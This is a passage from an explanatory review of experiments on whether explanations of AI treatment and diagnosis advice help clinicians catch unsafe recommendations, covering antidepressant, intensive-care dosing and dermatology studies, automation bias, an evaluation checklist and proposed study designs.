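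If 60% of explanations of bad advice contain a sign of the fault, doctors notice half of those signs, and they act on 80% of the ones they notice, then doctors act on a sign in 24% of cases of bad advice (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). The benefit is smaller than 24%, because doctors would have rejected some of that advice without an explanation.

Explanations may also do harm by strengthening automation bias, or over-reliance on automated suggestions. A doctor might take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice is sound, and not look for evidence against it. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference.

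Automation bias can be strong even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly, respectively.

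### Wrong antidepressants and four displays

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios came without advice, eight with a correct recommendation and four with a wrong one. The researchers wrote the recommendations and presented them as the output of machine-learning models, so the study didn't involve a reinforcement-learning policy or a series of decisions.

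Five experts had scored 24 antidepressants for every patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's accuracy is the average score of the drugs she chose. A wrong recommendation always had a score of 0, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Each clinician saw one wrong recommendation with each of four displays:

| What clinicians saw | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
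| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.357 | 0.333 to 0.381 |
| Wrong advice, no explanation | 0.298 | 0.250 to 0.345 |
| Wrong advice, with a note that it used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.311 | 0.262 to 0.359 |
| Wrong advice, with four features of the patient's history | 0.262 | 0.214 to 0.310 |
| Wrong advice, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 | 0.277 to 0.376 |

Averaged over the displays, wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy, to 0.299, while correct advice raised it to 0.384, which was not a significant change. The note about diagnosis codes was a placebo, meant to separate the effect of seeing an explanation from the effect of its content.

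When the advice was wrong, accuracy was lowest with the list of features, significantly lower than with no advice. Most of the drop came from the advice itself, not from the list making it more persuasive. Wrong advice without an explanation lowered accuracy by 0.059, and adding the list lowered it by a further 0.036. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, 0.036 is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain the further drop. Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference among the four displays.

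The prescribing rules were the most likely to expose the error, because they included reasons to avoid a drug. Clinicians given wrong advice were most accurate when they saw these rules, but that difference could also be due to chance. The experiment gives no good evidence that any of the explanations helped clinicians reject bad advice, and only weak evidence that the list of features made things worse.

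The clinicians showed little sign of knowing when the advice had misled them. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.65 after correct advice and 3.62 after wrong advice. Those more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful but followed them less often.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward round

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of this question for sepsis. In a simulation suite at Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care physicians made a ward round of six simulated patients. Each simulation had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physician examined the patient and prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, then saw the program's doses with four explanations on a large screen and prescribed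 again. Finally, she said whether she would stop the program's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers made up the recommendations without using a real program. They told the physicians that the system had performed well on past records but had not yet been tested prospectively. Each physician received safe advice for four patients, including the first, and unsafe advice for two. Unsafe advice was to give far too much or far too little of one or both treatments, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure was already high.

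Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (21% to 37%). The paper's abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion without stopping the treatment. Physicians asked for senior help in 36% of the safe trials, so including those cases would put the figure for safe advice between 36% and 65%. They had also asked for help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, so the program may not have prompted all the requests counted in the 92%.

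In this experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If a real program gave unsafe advice 5% of the time and doctors behaved as they did here, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000 and about 276 safe ones. Only 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. A hospital would therefore need to know how an explanation affects both the share of unsafe advice that doctors stop (83% here) and the share of safe advice they stop (29%), because an explanation that made doctors more suspicious of everything would raise both.

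A physician may also reject a dose and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

so that 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. Suppose a doctor first prescribes 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, the program recommends 0.50, and she settles on 0.18. Her influence score is 0.2. She would probably stop the recommended dose, but she has almost doubled her own.

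The average influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses did shift more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 compared with 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were much further from physicians' first choices. In at least one scenario, the shift seemed to come mainly from physicians who also asked for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have reversed it.

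In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about stopping the treatment. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave up their objection. That is too few for a reliable rate, but the result matters because doctors often discuss a program's advice with colleagues, who may defend it.

### Where the physicians looked

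The screen showed four explanations, using methods from earlier sections: a sentence about the gap in Q-values between the recommended treatment and its alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality after a dose change, the five most important features, and the three training examples that most influenced the recommendation.

Nagendran and colleagues examined whether physicians looked at these explanations more when the advice was unsafe. All 38 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, but only 19 had usable data. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one place. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations in unsafe trials and 704 in safe ones, a significant difference. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe trials and 75 in safe ones, which was not a significant difference.

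Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention in unsafe trials almost entirely to the recommendation itself, but their averages suggest a less clear split. If the averages of 94 and 75 fixations are for a single explanation, as they appear to be, all four explanations together drew about 376 fixations in unsafe trials and 300 in safe ones. That is a 25% increase, compared with about 45% for the rest of the screen, and it accounts for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few physicians to detect a difference for the explanations, so physicians may well have looked at the explanations somewhat more when the advice was unsafe.

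The time a doctor spends looking at an explanation also may not reflect how much they learn from it. They may stare at it because it is confusing, or see at a glance that the program has relied on a faulty reading. Physicians did not look back at the patient's chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, although they would have little reason to if the dose was obviously wrong. How useful they rated the explanations did not correlate with how much they had looked at them. The dosing experiment with 86 doctors found a similar mismatch between ratings and behaviour.

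### Why the simulation can't credit or blame the explanations

All the physicians saw explanations with every recommendation, so it is unknown how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without explanations. A doctor can refuse a large dose of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is already high without seeing an explanation. When the researchers piloted the cases, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels.

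Explanations can prevent few additional errors when doses are so extreme that physicians would reject most of them anyway. Suppose physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses unaided, and explanations led them to catch 24% of the rest, as in the earlier calculation. The total would rise to about 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 1,250 unsafe trials with explanations and 1,250 without. The simulation had 76 unsafe trials altogether. The researchers chose extreme doses to measure how often physicians would follow obviously dangerous advice, and the experiment measured this reasonably well.

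Each patient's explanations were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. If the feature chart listed low blood pressure and high lactate beside the safe dose, it listed them beside the dangerous dose too. A physician might have noticed that an explanation didn't fit the dose, but couldn't have learned from it how the program had reached the dangerous dose. The second step of the sequence was therefore largely missing. The researchers kept the explanations identical to avoid adding another condition to a small study, and they list this as a limitation.

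Physicians saw all four explanations at once, so the study also couldn't test whether any one of them would have helped on its own. They made only one decision per patient and never saw the results of accepting or refusing the advice.

### Skin diagnosis with and without an explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advice with and without explanations, which the simulation did not do. Participants saw photographs of skin conditions with an AI diagnosis that was usually right. Some saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

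In one study, 623 lay participants had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points if they saw only its diagnosis and by 13.4 points if they also saw a written explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the diagnosis alone and by 21.1 points with the explanation. The explanation made people follow the AI more in both cases, which is consistent with automation bias.

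The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the condition from a much longer list of possibilities. Wrong AI diagnoses hardly changed their accuracy, whichever display was used, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. Xu explains the difference in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI. He says experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. Medical students did the same task as the physicians and deferred to the AI more, which supports this view.

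However, the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen far, because their first answer, given without AI, was correct only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong AI diagnoses, or about 380 across the group. If the same rate held for those cases, they would have got only about 44 right unaided, or 11 for each of the four displays. A physician who replaced her own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer would not have changed the accuracy figure.

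When the AI was as accurate as usual, the physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation, a difference that was not significant. The written explanation did make their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague, even if it doesn't improve her own answer.

Other explanations of images have had better results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) reports that explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points compared with AI alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found that explanations that prompt doctors to make comparisons had the most consistently positive results. In one study of ten people, a display of the evidence for and against a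 diagnosis improved accuracy and made trust in the AI better justified. Such a display might also suit treatment decisions, since it would include reasons to refuse the recommended dose.

### A sensible explanation of a bad dose

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), lists 14 items that developers of clinical software should report about the explanations their software gives (XAI stands for explainable AI). Clinicians rate how relevant, coherent and actionable the explanations are on four-point scales. Developers assess other properties, such as correctness and whether different methods give consistent explanations. Brankovic and colleagues describe the checklist as provisional.

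In the checklist, coherence means how well an explanation agrees with medical knowledge and clinicians' own reasoning. Coherence is desirable when the advice is good. But when a program recommends a dangerous dose for a bad reason, an accurate explanation should seem incoherent to the doctor, so that she can recognise the fault. A team that picked the explanation method with the highest coherence ratings might therefore remove the signs doctors need to recognise unsafe advice.

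The checklist also advises developers to display only highly relevant and actionable variables. Its example of a less useful variable is the length of a patient's hospital stay, which a doctor can't change. But if a policy withheld norepinephrine because of a long stay, the doctor would need to see that variable.

Correctness is a useful check on coherence. Developers can test whether an explanation of a treatment policy is correct by changing the inputs it cites and running the policy again. Explanations that score high on coherence and low on correctness are the most dangerous, so developers should report both scores separately for good and bad recommendations. However, none of the 14 items requires comparing what clinicians decide with and without the explanation.

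### Varying the advice and the explanation separately

Nagendran and colleagues suggest an experiment with six conditions: safe or unsafe advice, each with a good explanation, a poor one or none. "Good" needs a careful definition, because a good explanation of bad advice should put the doctor off. For the man with pneumonia, the conditions might look like this:

| Explanation | Safe advice: a moderate dose of norepinephrine | Unsafe advice: another litre of fluid |
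| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Dose only | Dose only |
| Accurate | "His pressure is still low after two litres of fluid" | "The policy is mainly repeating the last fluid dose" |
| Misleading | A plausible reason that the policy didn't use | "His pressure is low and his lactate is high" |

To write the accurate explanations, researchers have to know why the policy made each recommendation. They could train a policy with a deliberate fault, such as a tendency to repeat the last dose, and confirm the fault by changing that input. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test that changed only the explanations. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features, had experts check that the results were not accidentally plausible, and didn't tell the clinicians. Obviously faulty explanations like these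 can show whether doctors read explanations at all. Misleading but plausible ones, like those in the table, are a harder test and probably closer to what a language model would write.

The unsafe doses should be ones that a panel of specialists would reject after some thought but that a busy doctor might accept. Suppose the experiment gave these results:

| Share of recommendations that doctors reject | No explanation | Accurate | Misleading |
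| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Safe | 25% | 27% | 20% |

With accurate explanations, doctors would have rejected unsafe advice 15 percentage points more often and safe advice only 2 points more often, so they would have become better at telling the two apart. If both rates had risen by 15 points, the explanations would only have made doctors more suspicious of advice in general. To detect a rise from 60% to 75%, researchers would need about 150 unsafe decisions per type of explanation, and somewhat more if each doctor made several of them. That is a large study for intensive care, but a study with extreme doses would have to be far larger.

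Whether physicians see the advice before or after deciding also matters. At Imperial, physicians prescribed before they saw the advice, which may have protected them from its influence. In the skin study, when the AI's answer came first, the share of physicians whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher with the written explanation. Each group had only about 19 physicians, so this difference amounts to three or four people and needs confirmation. A hospital program would often show its recommendation before the doctor has decided, so half of the doctors in a new experiment should see the advice first.

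A treatment policy also makes a series of decisions. Festor and colleagues avoided testing a series because the number of possible scenarios grows so quickly. With 25 treatments and four steps, there are 390,625 sequences. Researchers could instead use a simulator that calculates each patient's next state from the dose the doctor gives. They would assign each doctor one type of explanation for the whole session, since she will learn from the early patients how much to trust it. They would introduce the policy's fault at a step she can't predict.

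The doctor who accepts the extra litre at noon would see the man's oxygen level fall by four o'clock, when the program recommends fluid again. If she refuses this time, she has caught the error late, which a single-decision experiment would miss. But she might accept it again. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), which used simple yes-or-no treatment decisions, reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. An accurate explanation might help then, because "repeating the last fluid dose" would mean more to her after she had seen what that dose did.

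Suppose a policy wrongly recommends fluid at noon and again at four o'clock. Researchers should compare doctors over the whole course of treatment, for example by the total amount of harmful fluid they gave. The doctors whose patients are overloaded by four are mostly those who accepted the bad advice at noon. If accurate explanations led the more careful doctors to refuse at noon, most of the doctors with overloaded patients would be less careful ones, and comparing only decisions at four would make the explanations look less effective than they were.
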